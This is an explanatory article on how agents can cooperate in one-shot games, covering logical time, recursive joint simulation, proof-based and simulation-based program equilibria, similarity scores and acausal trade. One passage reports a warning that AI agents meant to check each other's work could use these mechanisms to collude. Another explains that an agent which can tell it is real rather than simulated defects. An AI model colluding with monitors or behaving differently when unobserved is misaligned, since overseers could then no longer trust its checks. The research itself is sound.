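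Players can still have an incentive to cooperate when only the last round counts. In a game of random length, the weight of each round equals the probability that it is the last, so counting only the last round can give the same incentives as counting all of them. This requires that the players not know which round is last. If both know that they will act after exactly ten minutes, no later version will respond to what they do then, so each gains 1 by defecting. Backward induction then removes the reason to cooperate at nine minutes, at eight, and so on.

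Choosing a single policy for all the versions doesn't solve this. If Column follows tit-for-tat, Row's best policy is to cooperate at every shorter time and defect at ten minutes, which gives a payoff of 3.

A defender of the argument could reply that Column treats its move in each shorter game as final, not as a rehearsal. When Row works out what Column would do with five minutes, it imagines a game in which Column has only five minutes. If Column's rule is to defect whenever its time is up, Column defects in that game too, and Row will find this out. But the reply assumes that Column uses the same rule however long it thinks, and that it chooses its move as the output of that rule, which is how an FDT agent reasons. A causal decision theorist with ten minutes would say that the outcomes of the shorter games are already fixed.

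The agents based on logical induction that drift into mutual defection learn from a history of all the similar agents they can examine, but they give no weight to the future. Each values only its one decision and ignores what later agents will learn from it.

### Short-sighted learners that cooperate

An agent that values only the present decision does not always defect, though. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes learners that face a long series of decisions and aim only at the reward for the current one. Each learner considers a set of hypotheses, which recommend acts and promise rewards for them. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects to get, the learner must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the tests yield less reward than it promised. The learner must also not overestimate its own rewards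 in the long run.

Two of these learners can end up cooperating in nearly every round of the dilemma. Suppose one of them gets 2 by cooperating and considers the hypothesis "defect and get 2.1". It has to test this by defecting, but the hypothesis fails if the other player also defects in at least half of the tests, because defecting then yields at most 2 on average. The tests can become so rare that they hardly affect how often the players cooperate. The learner never estimates what it would have gotten by defecting in the rounds when it cooperated, so the dominance argument doesn't apply. The link between the players' tests sustains cooperation, as punishment does in a repeated game.

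Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such learners can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each strictly more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed act. In the dilemma, each can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. They call this a folk theorem, but note that it is unrelated to the folk theorems for repeated games because their learners ignore future rounds. The theorem shows that some pairs of learners achieve such patterns, but other pairs that meet the same standard may come close to constant defection.

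### What the folk theorem allows

If a single game is one round of a repeated game, it also has the repeated game's many equilibria, which the folk theorem describes. Take any set of payoffs, one for each player, that some mixture of the game's outcomes would produce on average. If each player's payoff is above the lowest level to which the others can hold that player, then for every p close enough to 1, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those payoffs.

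In the dilemma, a player can hold the other to 1 by always defecting, so the theorem covers every mixture that gives both players more than 1. Both can get 2, or both can get only 1.01. The split can also be very uneven. For example, Row gets nearly 2.5 and Column barely more than 1 if Column always cooperates and Row defects in slightly less than half of the rounds, threatening constant defection if Column ever defects. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium.

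Demski thinks this makes very bad outcomes hard to avoid. Logical time may explain how cooperation is possible in a single game, but it gives the players no reason to expect cooperation. Players who can't communicate also have no obvious way to agree on one equilibrium.

Demski argues that playing the whole repeated game many times to find the best strategy only produces a longer repeated game, since there is "no further level" to move up to. Starting afresh would require the other player to forget what it had learned. He thinks this makes little sense if the first player keeps its own memory, and if the first player forgets too, it can't learn anything.

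### Learning from a player and teaching it

Demski traces the difficulty to a conflict that Shoham, Powers and Grenager describe in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006). When other players adapt, an agent that learns from them is also teaching them. Their example uses this game, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
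| Row chooses up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row chooses down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In any single round, down is better for Row whatever Column does. But if Row keeps choosing down, Column learns to choose left and Row gets 2 each round, whereas if Row keeps choosing up, Column learns to choose right and Row gets 3.

Under a common standard for learning algorithms, an algorithm has "no regret" if, in the long run, no fixed act would have earned more on average against the moves the other players actually made. Two players who cooperate for 100 rounds of the dilemma get 200 each. By this standard, each could have had 300 by always defecting, because the calculation holds the other player's moves fixed even though defecting could have changed them. Shoham and colleagues object that the standard requires constant defection and rules out cooperation through tit-for-tat. They also see little point in proving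 that a learning method reaches an equilibrium of the single game unless someone has explained why that should be the goal.

In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (2007), Fudenberg and Levine reply that how much teaching matters depends on who meets whom. If the same two players meet every time, each may try to influence the other, and the equilibria of the repeated game are the natural benchmark. In a large population with random, anonymous meetings, a player is unlikely to meet the same partner again soon, or anyone that partner has met. Short-sighted play is then nearly optimal, unless the players are extremely patient.

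Logical time could resemble either setting. If the later versions examine this particular pair of players, defecting can leave the defector worse off. If they learn from an enormous class of similar decisions, they learn almost nothing from one more. An agent might answer that all those decisions come from the same function and will change together, but this argument again relies on a shared procedure rather than on repetition.

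### Play without memory

A reader of Demski's post, migueltorrescosta, asked why players couldn't solve the single game by playing it repeatedly without memory. They would update their estimates of how likely each move is, but their strategies couldn't refer to particular earlier rounds, which would rule out tit-for-tat.

Demski replied that an agent without memory can't learn. He accepted that one can formally separate what an agent learns from what its strategies may depend on. But the agent itself still depends on earlier games, so a learning method with more strategy built into it will do better. In chicken, for example, a method could check whether driving straight teaches the other driver to swerve, and if so keep driving straight. The learning method would then contain the strategy that the rule was meant to exclude. He also couldn't see what situation this kind of play was supposed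 to represent.

The commenter dranorter thought the proposal was still partly right. A player can choose to stay in the logical past by working out an opponent's exact behaviour but refusing to look at parts of it. Memory could be limited in many ways at every step, so there might be no clear division into separate games. To dranorter, this messy arrangement looked more like logical time than a neat series of rounds did. Repetition is useful because it shows a player what would happen if it acted differently, and resetting the opponent's memory from time to time might be the best way to find out.

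JenniferRM, another commenter, suggested a version of the further level that Demski had ruled out. Before the first real move, a player imagines many possible starting assumptions for both sides, plays out the repeated game from each, and adopts whichever does best. The player then follows that choice with little further thought, like a fighter who watches a tournament, sees grapplers win and trains only as a grappler. JenniferRM doubted that this method was close to optimal. It also leaves the choice among equilibria open, because the result depends on which opponents the player imagines.

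Demski became interested in evolutionary stability, in which blind selection rather than reasoning picks out successful strategies. This avoids the endless loop of players reasoning about each other. A stable strategy must do well for those who use it and keep rival strategies from spreading, so the concept partly accounts for how current play affects later play.

### Why one simulation is not enough

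Demski is vague about the order of rounds and how much future rounds count. Kovarik and colleagues make both exact with recursive joint simulation, which they devised for AI agents whose code a computer can run. A device takes the two agents' programs, simulates them playing the game, and shows both agents the result before they choose. The agents care only about their payoffs, which depend only on what the real agents do.

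Suppose first that the device runs one simulation and that the simulated agents have no such device. Agents who see a simulation then know they are real. No other agent will see their moves before choosing its own, so both defect whatever the simulation showed. The simulated agents can't change this, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome of the real game. The arrangement is like playing the dilemma twice when only the second round counts.

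### Simulations within simulations

In the recursive version, simulated agents have the same device as real ones. To prevent an endless chain, the device has a fixed chance of refusing each time it is about to start a simulation. The procedure is:

1. With probability 1 − p, the device refuses, and the agents see an empty history. Otherwise, it first runs this whole procedure as a simulation and shows them the history that comes back.
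2. Both agents see the same history and choose their moves.
3. The device adds these moves to the end of the history and passes it up to the level above, if there is one.
4. The last pair of moves, which the real agents make, determines the payoffs.

If the device runs two nested simulations and no more, the innermost agents choose first, without seeing any earlier moves. The agents one level up see one pair of moves, and the real agents see two pairs. The innermost simulation finishes first even though it starts last, so it corresponds to the first round of a repeated game.

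| | Repeated game | Single game in logical time | Recursive joint simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds | Past meetings | Similar small games, and the same game with less thinking time | Simulations nested inside the present one |
| Later rounds | Future meetings | The same game with more thinking time | Simulations that contain the present one, and the real game |
| Weight of the future | Probability p of another round | Not specified | Probability p of each further simulation |
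| Rounds that pay | All | Only the actual game | Only the real game |

Suppose the chance of refusal is 1%, so that p = 0.99 and the device runs 99 nested simulations on average. If both agents apply grim trigger to the history they see, they cooperate at every level and get 2. An agent that always defects against a grim-trigger agent gets 3 only if the device refuses at the start, so that the real agents see no history. In every other case, the grim-trigger agent sees a defection and defects in the real game, and both get 1. The defector's expected payoff is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02.

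### The equivalence with a repeated game

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this holds for every game and every strategy, with any number of players. Besides strategic equivalence, which concerns only expected payoffs, they use a stronger condition. Two games are realisation-equivalent if every combination of strategies gives the same probabilities for each possible set of payoffs. The proof consists of two lemmas, both about a game that continues with probability p after each round:

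- Paying for every round, with payoffs scaled by 1 − p, is strategically equivalent to paying the full amount for the last round only, because round t has the weight p^t(1 − p) either way.
- The game that pays only for its last round is realisation-equivalent to recursive joint simulation. In both, the players see all earlier moves and choose again, and a sequence of t + 1 pairs of moves has the same probability.

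Together, the lemmas show that recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to the repeated game of random length, and therefore to the endless one. The spread of payoffs can still differ. For example, two agents who always cooperate get exactly 2 under recursive simulation, but in the game of random length with p = 0.99 they get 0.02 per round, so their total varies with the game's length and is 2 only on average.

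Strategically equivalent games have the same Nash equilibria, so recursive joint simulation has its own folk theorem.

The chance of a further simulation doesn't have to be constant. For example, a human overseer might have to pull a lever to start each one and lose patience at some uncertain point. The corresponding repeated game gives each round a weight equal to the probability that the chain of simulations stops there. If the device runs up to three simulations, each with probability 0.8, the four possible rounds have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512.

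A limit like this undermines cooperation in the dilemma if the agents know about it. Agents who see three simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who see two are either real or about to be watched by agents who will defect anyway, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to agents who see one simulation or none. Real computers always have some limit, so cooperation depends on the agents being unsure what it is.

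### The view from inside

The theorem compares whole strategies, as someone would before the game starts. An agent in the middle of the game, however, has seen m simulations and doesn't know whether it is being simulated itself. Kovarik and colleagues show that, whatever m is, the agent should assign probability p^n(1 − p) to being n levels below reality. This is also the probability that a repeated game lasts exactly n more rounds.

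With a 1% chance of refusal, the agent therefore has a 1% chance of being real. Suppose it has seen only cooperation and the other agent uses grim trigger. If the agent is real, defecting gets it 3. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and the real game ends in mutual defection, so it gets 1. Defecting again has an expected payoff of 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating. The agent doesn't have to bind itself in advance, since cooperation is still the better choice when it has to act.

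How to assign probabilities to one's own place in the world is controversial, particularly when an agent might face the same decision several times without remembering it. Here the problem affects only agents who don't yet know how many simulations lie beneath them. By the time an agent chooses, it knows the number, and each number occurs at most once in a run. Most competing methods then agree. Generalised single halfing is an exception, and it also gives odd answers in ordinary games. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a game has one round or two, it gives a player in the first round only a 1/3 chance of a second.

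### Enforcing unfair outcomes

Grim trigger can also support extortion. One of Kovarik and colleagues' examples requires one agent to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations it has seen is divisible by 10. Suppose Row defects in those cases and will defect at every later level unless Column still cooperates. With p = 0.99, these cases have a combined weight of about 10.5%, so Row gets about 2.10 and Column about 1.79. If Column refuses, it gets 1 instead of 0 at that level but only 1 at every later level. Cooperating is worth about 1.79, so Column does better to cooperate.

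In some games, the folk theorem allows outcomes that are worse for everyone than the equilibria of the original game. Kovarik and colleagues don't expect this to happen often in practice. Players have to hand their decision to a program that the device can simulate, and they would probably agree only if they expected to gain. Logical time lacks this safeguard, because a player can't opt out of having shorter versions of itself whose choices others might work out.

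### The contact that simulation requires

Recursive joint simulation gives agents a reason to cooperate that a causal decision theorist can accept. A simulated move appears in the history that the other agent sees, so it causally influences that agent's real move. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with superrationality, which relies on a link between choices that neither player observes and generally requires taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

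For the same reason, the theorem does not show that causally disconnected agents can cooperate. The real agents choose without affecting each other, but something must first collect both programs, run them together and show both agents the same history. Two civilisations beyond each other's horizon have no such device. Each could try to build its own, but it would have to guess the other's program exactly. The two devices would also have to stop after the same number of simulations, or the civilisations would see different histories. Demski's argument avoids the need for a shared device by letting each agent work out the earlier games for itself, but it has no comparable theorem behind it. (Programs that simulate each other separately raise further problems.)

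The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality, because an agent that knows it is real will defect. Some people think this is impossible in principle, since a conscious being might know that it is not a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues answer that an AI agent receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, which can be the same in both cases. Many simple programs already can't tell a test from real use.

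The practical difficulty is preventing a program from finding out whether it is being simulated. In an easy case, Alice and Bob each authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each wants to give a lot only if the other does. They each send her a program that reads a list of numbers and returns an amount. Cecile runs the recursive procedure on her own computer and donates what the top-level programs return. If her computer is secure, neither program can tell whether it is the real one. If the programs instead had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build replicas of the banks' systems that the programs couldn't distinguish from the originals.

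## Programs that cooperate by comparison, proof or simulation

Recursive joint simulation needs a device that runs both players' programs together. Programs that can read each other's code can do without this device, because each can work out for itself what the other will do. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave this setting its standard form, though others had described it in the 1980s.

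In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the others' code and returns a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The moves the programs make need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

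Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's file is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

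The same idea works for any game and any number of players. Everyone submits a program that plays an agreed part if all the programs are identical. If one player's program differs, the others make the moves that hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce. Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by choosing independently, possibly at random, and each gets at least that lowest payoff. This is a folk theorem for a game played once, and it doesn't require patient players because the programs punish a deviation within the same game.

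The theorem has the usual drawback of allowing too many equilibrium outcomes. In the dilemma, both players get 2 in one equilibrium. In another, Column always cooperates and Row cooperates half the time, so Row gets 2.5 and Column gets 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

CliqueBot is also fragile. Two copies will defect against each other if one has an extra space or a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". In AXRP's episode *49* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that players who write their programs separately would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Looser textual tests are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which entrants searched each other's code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

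Researchers have therefore looked for more robust programs, which respond to what the other program does rather than to its exact source code. Oesterheld says this kind of robustness is still an intuitive notion with no agreed definition.

### Cooperation by proof

FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if there is one. Otherwise it defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program "unexploitable" if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA proves only true statements about programs, so no opponent can get a payoff of 3 by defecting against it.

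Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This result is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports having seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out without hints what two FairBots do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

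The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the sentence "PA proves P". Löb's theorem says:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only if it can prove P, even though □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that PA is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

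*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* contains a short proof that starts from the assumption that PA proves □P → P. A standard technique for self-reference gives a sentence X that is equivalent to □(X → P), the statement that PA proves that X implies P.

1. Suppose X is true. Then PA proves X → P.
2. PA can check any proof that exists, including this one, so PA also proves X.
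3. From these two results PA proves P, and by the assumption P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that X implies P, and PA can carry them out itself. So PA proves X → P, which is exactly what X says. X is therefore true, PA can prove it, and P follows.

Now let A be "Row's FairBot cooperates" and B be "Column's FairBot cooperates". Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

1. From the programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
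2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So if □(A and B) holds, □A and □B hold as well.
3. Combining these, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and each player gets 2. Neither can gain by submitting another program, since nobody gets more than 2 against FairBot. The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so it still works if they are written in different languages. The programs can also search for proofs in different formal systems, provided these share a suitable common core.

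A related program, which Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call CIMCIC in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will cooperate". Suppose Row submits CIMCIC and Column submits FairBot. If CIMCIC cooperates, it has found a proof, and PA can verify this. PA can therefore prove that CIMCIC cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. This reasoning is itself a proof of the conditional CIMCIC is looking for, so both cooperate. The argument doesn't appeal to Löb's theorem, but it does depend on knowing that CIMCIC never cooperates for any other reason. *Some constructions* presents several such arrangements, though its author came to suspect that they rely on the same mechanism as Löb's theorem.

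### Stable and unstable loops

Two FairBots form a loop because each one's move depends on a prediction of the other's. The loop is stable if some combination of moves would make both predictions correct, as mutual cooperation and mutual defection each would. The FairBots both cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and finding such a proof leads each of them to cooperate.

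*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* compares FairBot with two programs that differ from it in small ways.

| Program | Searches for a proof that the other | If it finds one | If it doesn't | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| RaifBot | defects | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |
| ContrarianBot | cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Both cooperate |

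ContrarianBot tries to do the opposite of what the other program does. It searches for a proof in PA that the other program cooperates, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against a copy it can't succeed, since two identical programs can't make opposite moves. If PA proved that ContrarianBot cooperates with its copy, ContrarianBot would defect and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and both copies cooperate. "ContrarianBot cooperates with its copy" is then true but unprovable in PA. The two copies are not in equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that always defects gets 3. ContrarianBot finds no proof that this program cooperates, so it cooperates.

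RaifBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Although this rule seems more generous than FairBot's, two RaifBots defect against each other and get 1 each, because by Löb's theorem each can prove that the other defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent solutions, as they are for FairBot, but RaifBot reaches the worse one because it searches for a proof of defection. The post concludes that a system for predicting other programs can't be separate from the goals it serves. When several predictions would be self-fulfilling, the program has to specify which it prefers, for example by giving the system a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference.

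Two programs designed to reach different solutions may reach neither. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets RaifBot and both are limited to proofs of the same length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In the paper's proof system, the swap also turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates. Neither program finds the proof it searches for, so each makes its default move, and FairBot gets a payoff of 3 while RaifBot gets 0.

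Self-fulfilling proofs can also defeat a program's purpose. As a precaution, a program might defect if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Duclaux and colleagues prove that, given a long enough search, this program defects against everyone, although Critch and colleagues stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the conditional would be true whatever the other program does. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Logical counterfactuals have the same problem.

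### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that

- the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

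CooperateBot fails the test with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot passes this test, but proving this takes more than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the test in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. Once FairBot passes, PrudentBot treats it just as another FairBot would, and the argument from Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with its own copy and, like FairBot, is unexploitable.

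### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described so far might search for a proof forever. Critch studied a version, FairBot_k, that searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. A very short limit can make such programs behave strangely. For example, Critch and colleagues point out that RaifBot cooperates with DefectBot if its limit is ten characters, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample.

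Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem concerns a statement P(k) about a number k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then P(k) has such a proof for every k above some threshold. If P(k) is "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate", the theorem shows that they cooperate once k is large enough. Critch also proves that programs by different authors, with different limits, cooperate if each meets a general fairness condition and the limits are high enough.

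The theorem doesn't establish how high the threshold is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues formalise the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Critch assumed that a proof system can verify its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues define a specific system and prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. In an earlier version of the project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an automated pipeline reproved 40 of 45 results about pairs of programs without human help.

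The formalisation also leaves open whether PrudentBot, when proofs are limited in length, cooperates with FairBot or even with a copy of itself. PrudentBot has to prove that the other program's search would fail against DefectBot, and that proof may be longer than any the search itself covers. The answer depends on whether a proof system can show, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length n or less, which is an open question in logic. If the necessary proofs fit within the limit, the programs cooperate, and otherwise they defect.

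Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria of a game in which players choose among eight programs. Their payoffs differ slightly from those used here, with 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. Some equilibria have full cooperation, some have partial cooperation and some have none. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit the bounded FairBot with probability at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful programs become more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings depend on the same open question, and under the opposite assumption 95.9% of the populations ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot often survived alongside FairBot. This does no harm while everyone cooperates, but DefectBot can easily exploit a population made up only of CooperateBots.

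### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small element of chance. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, follows two rules:

1. With probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent, and make the same move.

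When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately. Every level above it copies that move, up to the real program, so both players get 2. With ε = 0.01, each program starts a chain of 99 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round.

Suppose now that the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability c. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the other player's expected payoff is

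2[ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

This increases with c as long as ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.01, a program that always cooperates gets 2, while one that always defects gets 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02. A constant defector also gets 1.02 against grim trigger in recursive joint simulation with a 1% chance of refusal. The condition that ε be at most 1/2 also matches the condition for repeated games, where 1 − ε is the probability of another round.

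An opponent can't do better by cooperating in simulations and defecting in reality, because its program receives the same input in both. Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Unlike FairBot, it can cooperate while its opponent defects, which happens with probability ε against DefectBot.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) shows that programs based on proof can cooperate with programs based on simulation. The ε-grounded FairBot, a simulator, provably cooperates with FairBot if FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulator will, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. CIMCIC also cooperates with the simulator. PrudentBot has to be modified slightly, because the simulator sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The modified PrudentBot accepts a proof that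 the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. CliqueBot defects against all of these programs.

Simulation is easier to apply to programs such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But Critch and colleagues argue that a well-designed proof search can be more efficient than mutual simulation, because it can go straight to the hypotheses that resolve the loop.

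### More players and longer histories

Oesterheld's program has access to only one earlier move, so it can't follow strategies that depend on a longer history. It also works badly with more than two players. If it simulated two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε the process might never end. Simulating one player at random avoids this but loses information. If Row simulates Column and Column defects, Row can't tell whether Column defected first or was punishing a third player for defecting, so Row doesn't know whom to punish.

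*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) removes these limits by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, it moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at each earlier round by removing numbers from the start of the sequence it passes to them. Every simulated program then has a lower count, so the simulations must end, and no program can determine how many rounds come after its own.

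These programs in effect build their own joint simulation device. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs that covers the same payoffs as the one for repeated games.

Without shared random numbers, the programs can disagree about which round they are in. They still sustain more equilibria than Oesterheld's original program. However, Cooper and colleagues prove that no method based on simulation can match Tennenholtz's full folk theorem in this setting. The same researchers also prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The dilemma used here is one of these games, since cooperating always gives the other player 2 and defecting always gives the defector 1. Exactly what simulation can achieve in other games is still unknown.

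### Policies that see only a difference score

Players may be unable or unwilling to reveal their whole code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies policies that receive only a number measuring how much they differ. In its main example, each player submits a threshold, and the player's policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4, so the player with the lower threshold cooperates with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 1/2.

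If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers its threshold by a small x. Row now defects with probability 2x, because its threshold has fallen by x and the score it receives has risen by x. Column's score has also risen by x, so Column defects with probability x. In the paper's example, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 4. Row gains 2x from its own defections but loses 3x from Column's, so lowering the threshold leaves Row worse off.

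With the payoffs used here, Row gains 2x and loses 2x. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but Row could lower its threshold to 1/2 and always defect without losing anything, which would reduce Column's payoff from 2 to 0.5. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, in which both players cooperate with a probability equal to the threshold. If neither threshold is above 0, both players defect, and this is an equilibrium too.

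A suitable difference score can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what the others can't prevent them from getting, so limited information need not rule out any of the equilibria that full transparency allows. But a given score usually allows far fewer. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that in symmetric games whose payoffs are sums of separate contributions, if the score meets some natural conditions, only one equilibrium can't be improved on for everyone, and it treats both players equally. This would exclude the split of 2.5 and 1 that Tennenholtz's theorem permits.

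### What each side must know about the other

Duclaux and colleagues study weaker information more generally. In their model, a program receives probabilities for what the other program might be, and cooperates only if it is confident enough that the other is one it would cooperate with. They measure transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the other program a signal removes. With a required confidence of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection when the signal removes 47% of the uncertainty, but full cooperation becomes possible at 48%. They see this partly as a warning, since AI agents meant to check each other's work could use the same mechanism to collude.

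They also prove that information about the other player's program can be useless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that makes any move it likes but looks the same to the other player. Then, if the players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, because Column's program can't respond to a replacement it can't detect, so Row gains 1 by switching to a program that defects.

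If two civilisations are beyond each other's horizon, neither can receive the other's code or a difference score. Each could try to guess the other's program, but if Row submitted a different program, that would not causally affect Column's guess.

A causal decision theorist can endorse FairBot in an ordinary program game because Column's program reads the code that Row submits, which means Row's choice of program causally affects Column's move. If Column has submitted FairBot, Row gets 2 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot. Once the programs are running, neither output causally affects the other. Critch notes that each program benefits from its decision before announcing it, because the benefit comes from the other program's prediction. The link between the outputs at run time is therefore logical, but it exists only because each program already has the other's code.

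The players need contact only before they move. Two groups could exchange programs, drift beyond each other's horizon, and then run the programs. This would secure cooperation only if each group could count on the other to run the program it had sent. Once separated, either group could switch to DefectBot without the other knowing, and a causal decision theorist would do so unless something prevented it.

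Groups that have never been in contact would have to infer each other's programs from general facts about how agents reason. Row might infer Column's program correctly because Column reasons the same way. Row could then treat its own choice of program as evidence about Column's choice, or as the output of a procedure they share. Row can use Löb's theorem to work out what two given programs will do, but not to find out which program Column has chosen.

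## Acausal trade between agents that never make contact

Agents that have never exchanged programs can still try to predict each other's choices from general knowledge. In acausal trade, each agent serves the other's goals because it predicts that the other does the same. According to Fox's *Acausal Trade*, the traders need not think alike, want the same things or even have direct evidence of each other's existence. This makes the idea more ambitious than Hofstadter's superrationality, whose players all had the same letter and knew how many others had received it.

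### The steps of a trade

An agent that wants to trade in this way has to do four things:

1. Infer which other agents probably exist. Fox suggests that intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent agent could expect others to arise elsewhere.
2. Estimate what those agents want and how they decide. It might simulate them, reason about them mathematically, or use its own thinking as a guide if theirs is similar.
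3. Find an exchange that both sides would identify without discussing it.
4. Carry out its own part, because whether it does so is linked to whether the others do theirs.

In an acausal trade, each agent promotes the other's goals where it is, and nothing passes between them. Fox imagines one agent whose goals mostly take time to achieve and another whose goals mostly take space. The first might be somewhere with plenty of space but little time, where it can do almost nothing for its own goals but a great deal for the second's. The second may be in the opposite position elsewhere. If each devotes the resource it has little use for to the other's goals, both can expect to achieve more.

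Acausal trade works only if the agents care about what happens in places they will never see. Fox thinks such concern is common, since people get upset about the suffering of strangers in distant countries and of people long dead. An agent that cares only about its own experiences has nothing to gain from the trade.

### A worked example

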